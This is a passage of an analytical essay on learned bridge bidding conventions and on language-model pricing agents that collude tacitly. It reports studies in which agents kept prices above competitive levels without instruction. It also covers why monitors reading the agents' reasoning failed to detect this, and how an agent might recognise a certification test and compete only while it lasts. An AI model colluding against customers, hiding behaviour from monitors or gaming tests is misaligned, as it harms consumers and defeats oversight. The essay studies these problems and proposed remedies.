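| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5's bidding | +1.24 ± 0.19 | 1,000 |

The first result is very weak evidence. If scores varied as much as in the 2024 test, the standard error over 64 deals would be about 0.75 IMPs, three times the reported advantage. The later gains are substantial, given that Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur one at about 1.5 IMPs a deal.

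Researchers also disagree about whether human examples are necessary. Gong, Jiang and Tian claimed to have beaten WBridge5 without the imitation stage. Kita and colleagues could not reproduce this result despite extensive attempts, and they did not explain the discrepancy.

### Winning because the opponents don't understand

WBridge5 interprets bids according to human methods. If a program opens one heart on four points and WBridge5 interprets the bid as showing at least twelve, some of the program's winnings may come from misinformation. Lockhart and colleagues pointed out that gaining points by "confusing" WBridge5 with unexpected conventions would be illegal in real bridge.

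They partly tested for this by looking at the roughly 20% of deals on which one side never bid, whichever programs were playing. On these deals their program couldn't gain by exploiting weaknesses in WBridge5's bidding. It still gained 0.37 IMPs a deal, so its own bidding had improved, though such deals leave less room for interesting bidding. A more direct test would be to give WBridge5 an accurate description of the learned system and play the same deals again. The fall in the learned program's score would measure how much it had gained from not disclosing its system.

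All four groups also trained on the bidding alone. They replaced the card play with a solver that calculates how many tricks each side would win if everyone could see all four hands and played perfectly. The solver's result is usually close to that of expert play, but it leaves out one disadvantage of bidding: opponents can use what they hear when they defend.

More recent evidence is sparse. In 2022 a program from the French company NukkAI outscored leading human players against the same computer opponents (Fortune, 2022), but the contest covered only card play. In 2024 Kita and colleagues knew of no program that consistently beat top humans at the whole game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) still used WBridge5 as its bridge opponent. With a search procedure added, its evolved bidding rules won between 60% and 73% of contests against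 the same rules without search, on average over five runs.

In one of those runs, the evolved rules gave credit for bidding a suit without limiting how high the bidding could go. The program bid up to contracts for all thirteen tricks that it couldn't make, and even with search it lost more than 5,000 points a board to WBridge5. This fault can be described in one sentence, which is rarely true of a fault in a neural network. Newer results are scarce, probably more because AI researchers now do little work on bridge than because of any limit on what current systems could learn.

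### Keeping the bidding usable for a partner

Lockhart and colleagues wanted a program that could partner with people. A program that invents its own language in self-play may do very well with a copy of itself but badly with anyone else, so they started from a human system, Standard American Yellow Card. They trained a network on a million deals in which WBridge5 used that system, rather than on records of human games. Every player in those deals used the same conventions, which the method requires. The network predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls on new deals.

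To improve on this imitation, the program searched before each call. It dealt the unseen cards at random and usually discarded deals on which the other players would have been unlikely to bid as they had. It then tried up to four plausible calls on each remaining deal, simulated the rest of the auction and scored the final contract. If a call had probability *p* before the search and a total score of *V* over *R* simulated auctions, its new probability was proportional to

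*p* × exp(*V* ÷ (*t*√*R*)).

The number *t* controls how far the search can move the program from its previous bidding. The formula keeps the old probability, so a call that the program rarely made becomes common only if its results are very good. A network then learned to imitate the adjusted choices, and the process repeated.

The two versions of the program differed in their simulated partner. In the "compatible" version, the partner always used the original imitation of WBridge5. If the program tried a new meaning for a bid, the partner misinterpreted it, the score fell and training discouraged the change. In the "partnership" version, the partner was the latest copy of the program, so the two could change their bidding language together.

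The researchers tested each version as a partner by having it replace one of the four WBridge5 players at a table. A positive score means that WBridge5 did better with that version than with another copy of itself.

| Program | IMPs per deal as WBridge5's partner | IMPs per deal as a pair against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Compatible version, with search during play | +0.48 | +0.56 |
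| Partnership version, with search during play | +0.12 | +0.85 |

Keeping to a language that WBridge5 could understand therefore lowered the program's score by 0.29 IMPs a deal when it partnered itself and raised it by 0.36 when it partnered WBridge5. Even the partnership version remained a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than WBridge5 itself was. Lockhart and colleagues attributed this to its human-style starting point and cautious updates, which kept it from moving to a very different bidding system.

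A human expert, who was one of the paper's authors, also played with the compatible version, without search during play. The expert played each of 32 deals eight times, once in every seat with the learned program as partner and once in every seat with WBridge5, without knowing at the start of a deal which program it was. The learned program did better than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs a deal, but the standard error was 0.76, so luck could easily explain the difference. The expert judged that the learned program followed Standard American Yellow Card and differed from WBridge5 in judgement, not system. The learned program preferred simple auctions that would still work if the partners slightly misunderstood each other, and it bid a little more aggressively when the opponents were also bidding.

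The researchers ignored bridge's disclosure rules, but noted that because the program had to partner WBridge5, it was tied to a system that complies with them. This meets most of the disclosure requirement, but not all of it. Law 40 also covers what partners know from experience, so opponents would be entitled to hear about the extra aggression. A program can nominally play a familiar system while its actual bidding drifts from the published description.

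### Disclosure by sampling

To explain what their program's opening bid of one heart shows, developers could deal a million random hands, give each to the program as dealer, and keep those on which it bids one heart. They could then count each hand's high-card points (four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack) and the length of each suit.

Tian and colleagues inspected one of their best models in a similar way and compared its opening bids with those in Standard American Yellow Card. These are five of the nine bids they described.

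| Opening bid | Learned program | Standard American Yellow Card |
|---|---|---|
| One club | 10+ points | 12+ points, 3+ clubs |
| One heart | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts | 12+ points, 5+ hearts |
| One no trump | 12–17 points, balanced | 15–17 points, balanced |
| Two clubs | 6–13 points, 5+ clubs | 22+ points |
| Two hearts | 8–15 points, 5+ hearts | 5–11 points, 6+ hearts |

An opponent who had only the right-hand column would badly misjudge the program. For example, it opens two clubs on ordinary hands with clubs, while the human system reserves that bid for the very strongest hands. The learned system is still fairly natural, since most of these bids show length in the suit they name.

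A hand with 12 points and five hearts fits the ranges for the program's openings of one club, one heart, two hearts and perhaps one no trump, so the ranges don't show which bid the program would choose. When it opens one heart, only its partner can draw conclusions from the fact that it didn't open two hearts.

The full distributions would help the opponents. Suppose the program opens one heart on 80,000 of the million hands, and that 10% of these have 4–7 points, 35% have 8–11 and 55% have 12–16. The opponents can treat the bid as fairly sound. If instead 55% had 4–7 points and 10% had 12–16, they should bid much more boldly, although the range would still be 4–16. With 80,000 hands, the standard error of the 10% figure is only about 0.1 percentage points.

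Small samples are less reliable. If the developers keep just 100 hands, the standard error of the same figure is 3 percentage points. Worse, a second meaning that accounts for 1% of the bids has a 37% chance of not appearing, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Large samples of rare auctions take a long time to collect. For *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model in the Game of Bridge*, Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020) needed deals on which West would open four spades and North would double, under rules written by experts. Only 10,007 of 70 million random deals qualified, or about one in 7,000. The software that Tian and colleagues used could play 50,000 auctions in less than a minute on one graphics processor, so 70 million would take about a day. Collecting as many examples of a response that occurs on 1% of those auctions would take more than three months by the same method.

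Developers can save most of this time by building the auction one call at a time. In another run by Ventos and colleagues, 8.2 million deals produced 10,105 hands for West that qualified for four spades. North then doubles in roughly one in nine deals of the other cards. Redealing those cards about nine times for each saved West hand would produce some 10,000 examples from about 8.3 million deals in total, instead of 70 million. Developers could also wait until an opponent asks about a particular auction and sample only that one.

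Searching before each call can make even this impractical. If every call took a second, 8.3 million calls would take more than three months on one machine. Sampling the network without the search would be quicker, but it would describe a slightly different player.

The meaning of a bid also depends on its context. Before each deal, the organisers fix which sides are vulnerable, meaning their bonuses and penalties are larger. There are four combinations of vulnerability and four positions in which a player may open, so even the opening bids need 16 separate descriptions. Averaging these descriptions could hide that the program bluffs often in one position and never in another. The developers would also have to redo the descriptions after any further training.

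An accurate description of a bid can still be useless to the opponents if it leaves out which holdings occur together. For example, a program might open two diamonds with either six hearts and two spades or six spades and two hearts, equally often. It then holds an average of four cards in each suit, but never exactly four in either. Giving separate distributions for hearts and spades helps only a little, because they would also fit a program that held either six cards in both suits or two in both. The estimation network in the 2019 system has the same limitation, because it outputs a probability for each card but not for combinations of cards.

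The developers could give a computer opponent all the sampled hands, or a copy of the program to query. People need a summary, and someone has to decide what to leave out. A learned system may therefore be easier to disclose completely to another program than to the people meant to supervise it.

Sampling works well in bridge partly because the hidden information is simple. A tester can deal any hand, and a bidding network receives only the cards, the auction and the vulnerability, so it cannot distinguish a test from a match. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may have many clues that it is being tested, and the information it might pass to another agent is harder to list than the 52 cards in a pack.

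### Turning behaviour into rules

A short list of rules would be easier to use than thousands of hands. Ventos and colleagues tried to produce one for South's decision after West opens four spades, North doubles and East passes. South can pass and try to defeat four spades, or bid and try to make a contract. Bridge experts had not agreed on a precise rule for choosing between the two.

The researchers dealt 1,000 hands for South and, for each one, generated 1,000 possible layouts of the other cards. A solver calculated the scores with all four hands visible, and the researchers labelled each South hand "pass" or "bid" according to which scored better on average. They removed 39 unclear cases, leaving 961 hands, 623 of them labelled "pass". The "black box" they set out to explain was this simulation, not a neural network that had learned to bid.

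Two programs then searched for rules that reproduced the labels. On hands not used in training, a decision tree with an average of 22 nodes matched the labels 89.8% of the time. A set of six rules matched them 83.5% of the time, and a set of 20 matched them 88.2% of the time. Always passing would have matched them about 65% of the time.

Bridge experts produced the most readable result by taking one of the decision trees, removing conditions that had little support and rewriting the rest as five rules. For example, South should bid with no spades, with at least six cards in another suit, or with at least 16 points. The rules matched the labels for 90.6% of 961 hands, but this figure is somewhat inflated because those hands included the ones used to produce the tree.

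Five rules that are right nine times in ten are impressive as advice to a player, but as disclosure they leave about 90 of the 961 hands unexplained. If the errors are scattered at random, opponents lose little by relying on the rules. But if a pair of programs had a private meaning for those exceptions, opponents relying on the rules would miss it, even though the rules were still 90% accurate. Developers should test whether the exceptions have anything in common and whether the partner responds to them differently.

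### What computer championships require

Computer bridge championships have mostly avoided the problem by restricting what programs may play. The organiser explained in *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* (Levy, 2005) that contestants had to submit their bidding and card-play agreements a month before the event, so that developers had time to enter the details and program defences. The robots therefore needed few explanations during play, and a person typed in any that the rules required.

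The ACBL's *Allowable Systems and Conventions*, the championship's rules on bidding methods, generally bars non-standard systems that would require opponents to do extensive programming. It also forbids artificial opening bids at the one level. It requires an explanation of natural bids that show unusual strength or shape, but not of most familiar conventions, including Blackwood.

The program that Tian and colleagues trained would have to explain its one heart opening on as few as four points. Its one club opening might be illegal, because the description gives no minimum number of clubs and a natural bid of a minor suit must show at least three. Its developers could discover both problems by sampling. But the championship's procedure assumes that they already know what to write on the convention card, and they would have to work that out from the program's behaviour.

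Websites for human players face a related problem. On Bridge Base Online, players can click on a robot's bid to see what it means. Before making a bid, they can also see how their robot partner will interpret it, according to the instructions for one of the site's tournaments (Bridge Base Online, 2025). This works if the robot follows the displayed meaning.

Ben, an open-source robot based on neural networks, apparently didn't always follow its published system. In March 2024 its developers on Bridge Base Online added rules to make it "obey conventions more", such as Blackwood (Bridge Base Online, 2024). Forcing a program to follow its published system is cruder than describing what it learned, but opponents are much more likely to understand the result. *More About the Bots*, an organiser's page for an unofficial robot championship in 2024, reports that Ben had done well in tests against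 GIB, an older rule-based robot, but had not beaten WBridge5.

### Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

Researchers have also tried to stop arbitrary conventions from forming during training. They tested two of the main methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain colour or number, and a perfect game scores 25. A hint must be true, but partners can give it an extra meaning, so "these cards are red" might also mean "play your newest card".

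Programs trained by self-play become very good at this with their usual partners but can do very badly with others. In experiments that Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster published in 2020, one type of program averaged about 24 points with its training partner and only about 2.5 with programs from separate runs of the same training.

Their remedy, other-play, trains a program with a partner that has randomly relabelled interchangeable parts of the game, such as the card colours. The program's hint about red cards may reach its partner as a hint about blue ones, so a private meaning for "red" no longer works. The five colours can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways, and the program learns the strategy with the best average score over all of them.

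The researchers illustrated the idea with a game in which two strangers separately choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Players trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, but two who trained separately match only one time in nine and receive an average of 0.11. Players trained through other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can still tell apart from the rest if the levers are relabelled. They receive 0.1 less than self-play players do with a familiar partner, but 0.79 more on average with a stranger.

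In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score with separately trained partners from about 2.5 to 15, and to 22 when the programs also learned to predict facts about their own cards. The restriction barely lowered scores with the usual partner, which stayed close to 24.

This would not transfer easily to bridge bidding. Spades outrank hearts, and the major suits score more than the minors, so the suits are not interchangeable in the auction. Other-play could be more useful in defence. A defender with both the two and the three of a suit can usually play either first without affecting the number of tricks won. Randomly relabelling the two cards would prevent a program from using their order as a signal.

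Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues introduced in 2021, changes how a program interprets its partner. During training, the program assumes that its partner's past actions were random, but plans for sensible play from then on. It can still use the literal content of a hint, because the rules guarantee that hints are true, but it learns nothing from which hint the partner chose. This removes conventions almost completely, but it also makes the program weaker, averaging about 21 points.

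Developers can recover the loss by training more programs in levels. They train a second program to assume that its partner acted like the first, then a third to assume that its partner acted like the second. By the fourth level, the average was back to about 24, and programs from separate training runs did nearly as well together. The programs had developed conventions again, but each convention was a predictable response to the level below.

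Bridge lacks Hanabi's truthful hints. As Tian and colleagues observed, bids have no predefined meaning and don't reduce uncertainty by themselves. A first-level program would therefore ignore its partner's bids and name the contract that looked best from its own cards. A second-level program could infer that a partner who bids spades probably has spades. The method might thus arrive at natural bidding before anything like Blackwood, and developers could stop at the last level that people found easy to follow. Judging by Lockhart and colleagues' figures, stopping there might lower the program's score by a few tenths of an IMP per deal, though they restricted their program in a different way.

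Later work found limits to both ideas. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible solutions, so separately trained programs also need a common way to choose between them. In the same year, Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with an other-play program and with a rule-based one. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. A program can be predictable to others that learned by the same method and still make little sense to a human, so developers who want people to be able to inspect a convention have to test it on people.

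## Pricing agents that collude without a message, and the penalties tried on them

A bridge bid or a Hanabi hint is meant to inform a partner, so an investigator knows there is a message to interpret. Two shops' pricing programs may exchange nothing except the prices they show customers, yet still keep those prices high because each would respond to a cut by the other with a cut of its own.

The price cut is itself the signal in this convention, so an operator would have little to write on a system card. The most useful disclosure would be how its program reacts to a price cut, but the operator may not know that if nobody ever cuts prices.

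### How the threat of retaliation keeps prices high

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. In each period they choose prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the same time, and firm 1 sells

100*x*₁ ÷ (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1) units, where *x*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ) ÷ 0.25).

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) calculates two reference prices for this market. When both firms charge $1.473, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium and treat it as the competitive outcome. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.925.

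| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.66 | $1.925 | $41.17 | $19.99 |

If both firms charge $1.925, firm 1 can earn an extra $7.42 by cutting its price to $1.66. In a market that opened only once, it would. But suppose firm 2 answers by charging $1.473 in the next period, after which both return to the high price. Firm 1 then loses $11.45 in that period. If it values a dollar in the next period at *δ* dollars now, the cut doesn't pay as long as

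11.45*δ* ≥ 7.42, or *δ* ≥ 0.65.

If firm 2 threatens never to return to the high price, a *δ* of 0.39 is enough. Firms that change their prices every day have a *δ* very close to 1, so even mild retaliation can deter them.

When the threat of retaliation works, neither firm carries it out, so an investigator will find two steady high prices in the sales records but no retaliation.

### From tables of numbers to language models

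In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs could learn this behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table with a score for every price *p* it could charge after every combination *s* of last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another. After each period it updates the score:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α*[profit + *δ* × the best score available next period].

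The number *α* sets how fast the program learns. Because the update includes the profit expected from the next period onward, a price cut that provokes the rival ends up with a low score. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) forced one such program to cut its price. Its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money.

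Q-learners begin by charging random prices and may need millions of periods to learn, so few firms would want to train one on real customers. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues didn't know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without nearby competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition and didn't just predict demand better. The study could not show whether the programs retaliated against price cuts.

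Language models can collude without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise profit and let them keep written notes between periods. The agents priced above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid a price war. Riemer and colleagues found that a much smaller reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could also price above that level, without the notes. Its average price was $1.669 in 20 runs of 300 periods that started near the competitive price of $1.473. The firms earned 44% of the extra profit they would have made from perfect collusion.

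The size of the price increase depends on the number and type of agents in the market. Keppo and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that prices rose by 22% with two patient language-model agents and 36% with three, but by only 11% with four and 3% with five. When they set Q-learners against language models, prices stayed near the competitive level.

### High prices that nobody enforces

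A high price may also be a mistake, or a habit that has nothing to do with the rival. To test for this, Tran and Yu copy a running market and its agents, then force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. The copy and the original use the same random numbers, so any lasting difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the cut. Even a firm that maximises only its current profit will follow a rival's cut by 29% to 44%. Evidence of collusion therefore requires that the rival retaliate more than such a firm would and that the cut lose money.

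Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different scripted rivals. When the rival always copied the agent's last price, the agent learned to keep its price high. It never learned to retaliate, because this rival never cut first. When the rival often undercut it, the agent learned to match the cuts.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about $2 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against the copying rival, neither agent reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut gained 39% of a period's competitive profit. In the pair trained against the cheating rival, the other agent matched the cut, and the agent that cut first lost 18%. The two pairs' sales records were practically identical, but only the second pair had a convention.

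That convention was weak. Only four of nine training runs against the cheating rival produced a pair of agents that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable when the other agent matched them. Of the nine untrained models that Tran and Yu tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

These results also weaken some of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had inferred retaliation partly from the way one agent's price followed the other's. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent they had told to consider only the current period, even though such an agent has no reason to punish the other.

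Customers pay the same high price whether agents misjudge their market or collude through retaliation. If an agent misjudges its market, its operator can correct it with better information, but the same information might help agents that retaliate to collude more profitably.

Reading agents' written reasoning is not a reliable way to detect collusion. Several of the models that Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars but never started one. Even an accurate account of profitable pricing may contain nothing that looks like a conspiracy. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports that GPT-5's written reasoning accurately reflected how it set prices, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level.

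Riemer and colleagues altered their model's internal numerical states to make its pricing more or less competitive. The firms' share of the collusive profit ranged from 1% to 78%. Another copy of the model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout, and a panel of seven judge models did no better.

### Warnings, fines and suspensions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties could succeed where a written prohibition failed. The firms in their study compete in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to sell and the total quantity determines the price.

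The experiment builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which two firms that could not talk to each other divided two products between them. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival had the opposite costs. Each product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it that the two firms sold. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm sells about 47 units of the product it makes for $40 and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the product it makes for $40, each can earn $1,800 a round, and the price of each product rises from $63.33 to $70.

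Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the ungoverned one, they prompted each firm to maximise its long-run profit. In the "constitutional" one, they added to the prompt a ban on colluding, dividing up products and restricting output, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring the firm's decisions.

The "institutional" regime added enforcement. After each round, a program called the Oracle checked the public sales figures against fixed thresholds. It looked for firms that changed their output in step, kept their quantities unusually similar, dominated a product or specialised. Another program, the Controller, applied penalties from a published rulebook and recorded them in a permanent log. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and finally a suspension. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit towards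 a lower fine. Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to regain good standing.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. They ran each of the six pairs 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime. They gave every run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

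| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, three mixed pairs | 2.93–3.60 | 2.73–3.47 | 1.60–1.93 |

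Enforcement lowered the mean tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance, and by 1.21 compared with the written prohibition. All six pairs improved. If enforcement had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time (2 in 64). This is much weaker evidence than the study's smallest p-values suggest. Those are around 10⁻¹⁸, but they were calculated as if all runs were independent, and runs of the same pair have a lot in common.

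The prohibition had little effect on average, but it seems to have helped Grok and made GPT-5 Mini worse. The results were also disappointing in Riemer and colleagues' pricing market, where telling agents to avoid collusion cut the firms' share of the collusive profit from 44% to 19% but raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90. The agents priced so badly that both customers and firms lost.

Fines don't always work either. Riemer and colleagues had another copy of their model act as a "Warden" that fined the firms. The share of the collusive profit fell only from 44% to 39%, well within the margin of error. It is unclear why the results differed, because the Warden used its own judgement while the Oracle used fixed thresholds, and the markets and models also differed.

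Besides penalties, the institutional firms received notices every round telling them to diversify across products, which is exactly what the collusion tier rewards. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the advice.

The published rules didn't deter most offences either. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Some of the firms it acted against may have been innocent. The experiment included no firms known to be competing honestly, so it can't provide a false-positive rate.

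### What the collusion tier misses

The tier depends on two measures of market division. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a firm's quantities across the two products, divided by their mean. It is 0 if the firm sells the same amount of both and 1 if it sells only one. The researchers compare both measures with their values at the Nash equilibrium.

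Neither measure includes the price. Here are four outcomes in Lin and colleagues' market, in which the two firms mirror each other.

| Units each firm sells (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | CV | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 4 |
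| 30 and 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues' agents often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, even though customers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium. Two firms that each sell 30 units of each product charge as much as a pair that has divided the market completely, yet they are placed in tier 0. The Oracle might flag them because their quantities are similar, but they would count as a success in the study's main result.

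Average total profit fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with enforcement. This suggests that the firms had been gaining from their coordination, but part of the fall is the fines themselves. Prices and customer welfare would be better measures of whether the penalties helped.

### Antitrust law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between firms. Two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other's signs are usually within the law if they have not agreed to do so. The Fantoni–Nunes case raised a similar problem, because the investigators had found only a pattern and the charge required them to show that the signals were "prearranged".

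In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), hotel guests complained that competing Las Vegas hotels had licensed the same price-recommendation software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal of the case in August because the hotels had bought their licences independently. According to the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, an agreement among the hotels to follow the recommendations would undoubtedly have been illegal. But the guests had given up that argument on appeal (Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*), so the ruling doesn't settle how much evidence of a hidden agreement would be enough. The court refused to rehear the case in December (on the 11th, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*).

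Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a different result in July 2026, in a case brought by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels over software from the same company. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations, described by Martino, Weiss and colleagues, that the hotels supplied current, non-public data on prices and occupancy and followed the software's recommendations about 90% of the time.

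*AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that the court borrowed an analogy from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. If a person may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

The rulings may conflict, and *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) raises the prospect of Supreme Court review. The cases also differ on their facts. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if competitors pooled sensitive, non-public information through the software, and fails if they did not. Neither case covers two firms with separate programs that react only to public prices. Such firms have pooled no information, and a court would have trouble finding even an indirect agreement.

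Riemer and colleagues cite a recent California law, Assembly Bill 325, that goes further by protecting plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. In June 2026 consumers sued petrol-station operators in the state, including Walmart, Marathon and BP, over an AI pricing tool, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

European law has much the same gap. In *Agentic AI*, the lawyers Prompers, Ford and colleagues explain that parallel conduct is lawful unless the firms have an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of deliberate coordination. If the conduct is illegal, a firm can't blame its algorithm. The European Commission treats a pricing program like an employee under the firm's control, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The lawyers expect regulators to ask whether the firm could have predicted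 or prevented what its program did. A firm could answer more easily if it had tested how its agent responds to a price cut.

### Certifying pricing agents before use

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Riemer and colleagues propose that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. Examiners would put each agent in simulated markets with copies of itself and with other agents known to compete or collude. They would judge it by its prices and profits, not its stated reasons. To pass, an agent would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, so one that priced too badly to make a profit would fail. The tests would stay off the public internet, and changing the agent's prompt or training would void its certificate.

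One objection is that simulated markets are too simple. Riemer and colleagues answer that a real market, with its stable competitors and predictable demand, may be even easier to collude in. That may be true of two petrol stations in a small town, but Keppo and colleagues found a price increase of only 3% with five agents, so a test with two may predict little about a larger market. Agents can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices by ten, six of seven untrained model set-ups moved to a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices.

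Another objection is that people may lawfully follow each other's prices, so programs should be allowed to as well. Riemer and colleagues reply that the law tolerates this among people because they find it difficult to sustain, and that AI agents don't. Tran and Yu's results make the claim about AI agents doubtful for now, since most of their agents could not enforce a high price. The claim is better supported for Q-learners.

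Collusion is hard to infer from its effects in a real market, because prices can be high for many reasons and nobody knows exactly what the competitive price would be. Critics may also say that courts can already make this inference, but in a simulation the examiner chooses the demand and can calculate the competitive price. This seems the best argument for testing agents in advance.

Safeguards such as instructions and randomised decisions might be enough, although the failed instructions are evidence against this. Riemer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 responded to instructions better than the small model did. Firms also have little reason to adopt a safeguard that lowers their own profits.

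An agent might recognise a certification test and compete only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions under test conditions. Riemer and colleagues suggest probing the model's internal states for signs that it has recognised a test. Adding Tran and Yu's forced price cut would also help, because regulators cannot tell from profits alone whether an agent is colluding or just has a bad habit. Regulators would then need a copy of the agent, which its owner may be reluctant to provide.

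### Informers and hidden prices

Authorities catch many human cartels because a member confesses, and each member has to worry that another will confess first. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of MAN, which revealed a cartel of European truck makers to the European Commission and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion. The Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion.

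An AI agent can confess only if it can recognise and report what it has been doing. A Q-learner cannot, because it has only a table of scores and no concept of a cartel. If a language model does report its rival, an investigator has to check whether the report is true, because rewarding informers also encourages false accusations.

Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee that doesn't require a confession. The authority promises to top up the revenue of the first firm to cut its price, but only if its rivals then cut theirs in retaliation. In the two-firm example, a firm gains $7.42 by cutting its price to $1.66, and retaliation costs it $11.45. If the authority makes up the $11.45, the cut is profitable whatever the rival does. Both firms know this, so the threat of retaliation no longer keeps the price high. In theory they return to competitive pricing at once and the authority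 never pays.

The scheme assumes that the agents understand the offer and respond to it. An agent that always charges a fixed markup would keep doing so. Agents might also take turns cutting prices and retaliating to collect the payments. And the authority has to recognise collusion before it makes the offer, or it would subsidise ordinary price competition.

Market designers can instead make cheating on a cartel harder to detect. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time to retaliate. A platform could show its agents only average prices, with a delay, or regularly change which agents meet. This resembles the screens used in bridge, which block signals without anyone having to decode them. But customers need to see prices, and a rival's program can usually read the same page.

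Mixing different programs is another option, but the evidence is inconsistent. In Keppo and colleagues' study, Q-learners disrupted collusion among language models. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, however, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models. Models from different suppliers may not differ much if they all learned from similar text.

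### What it means to punish a model

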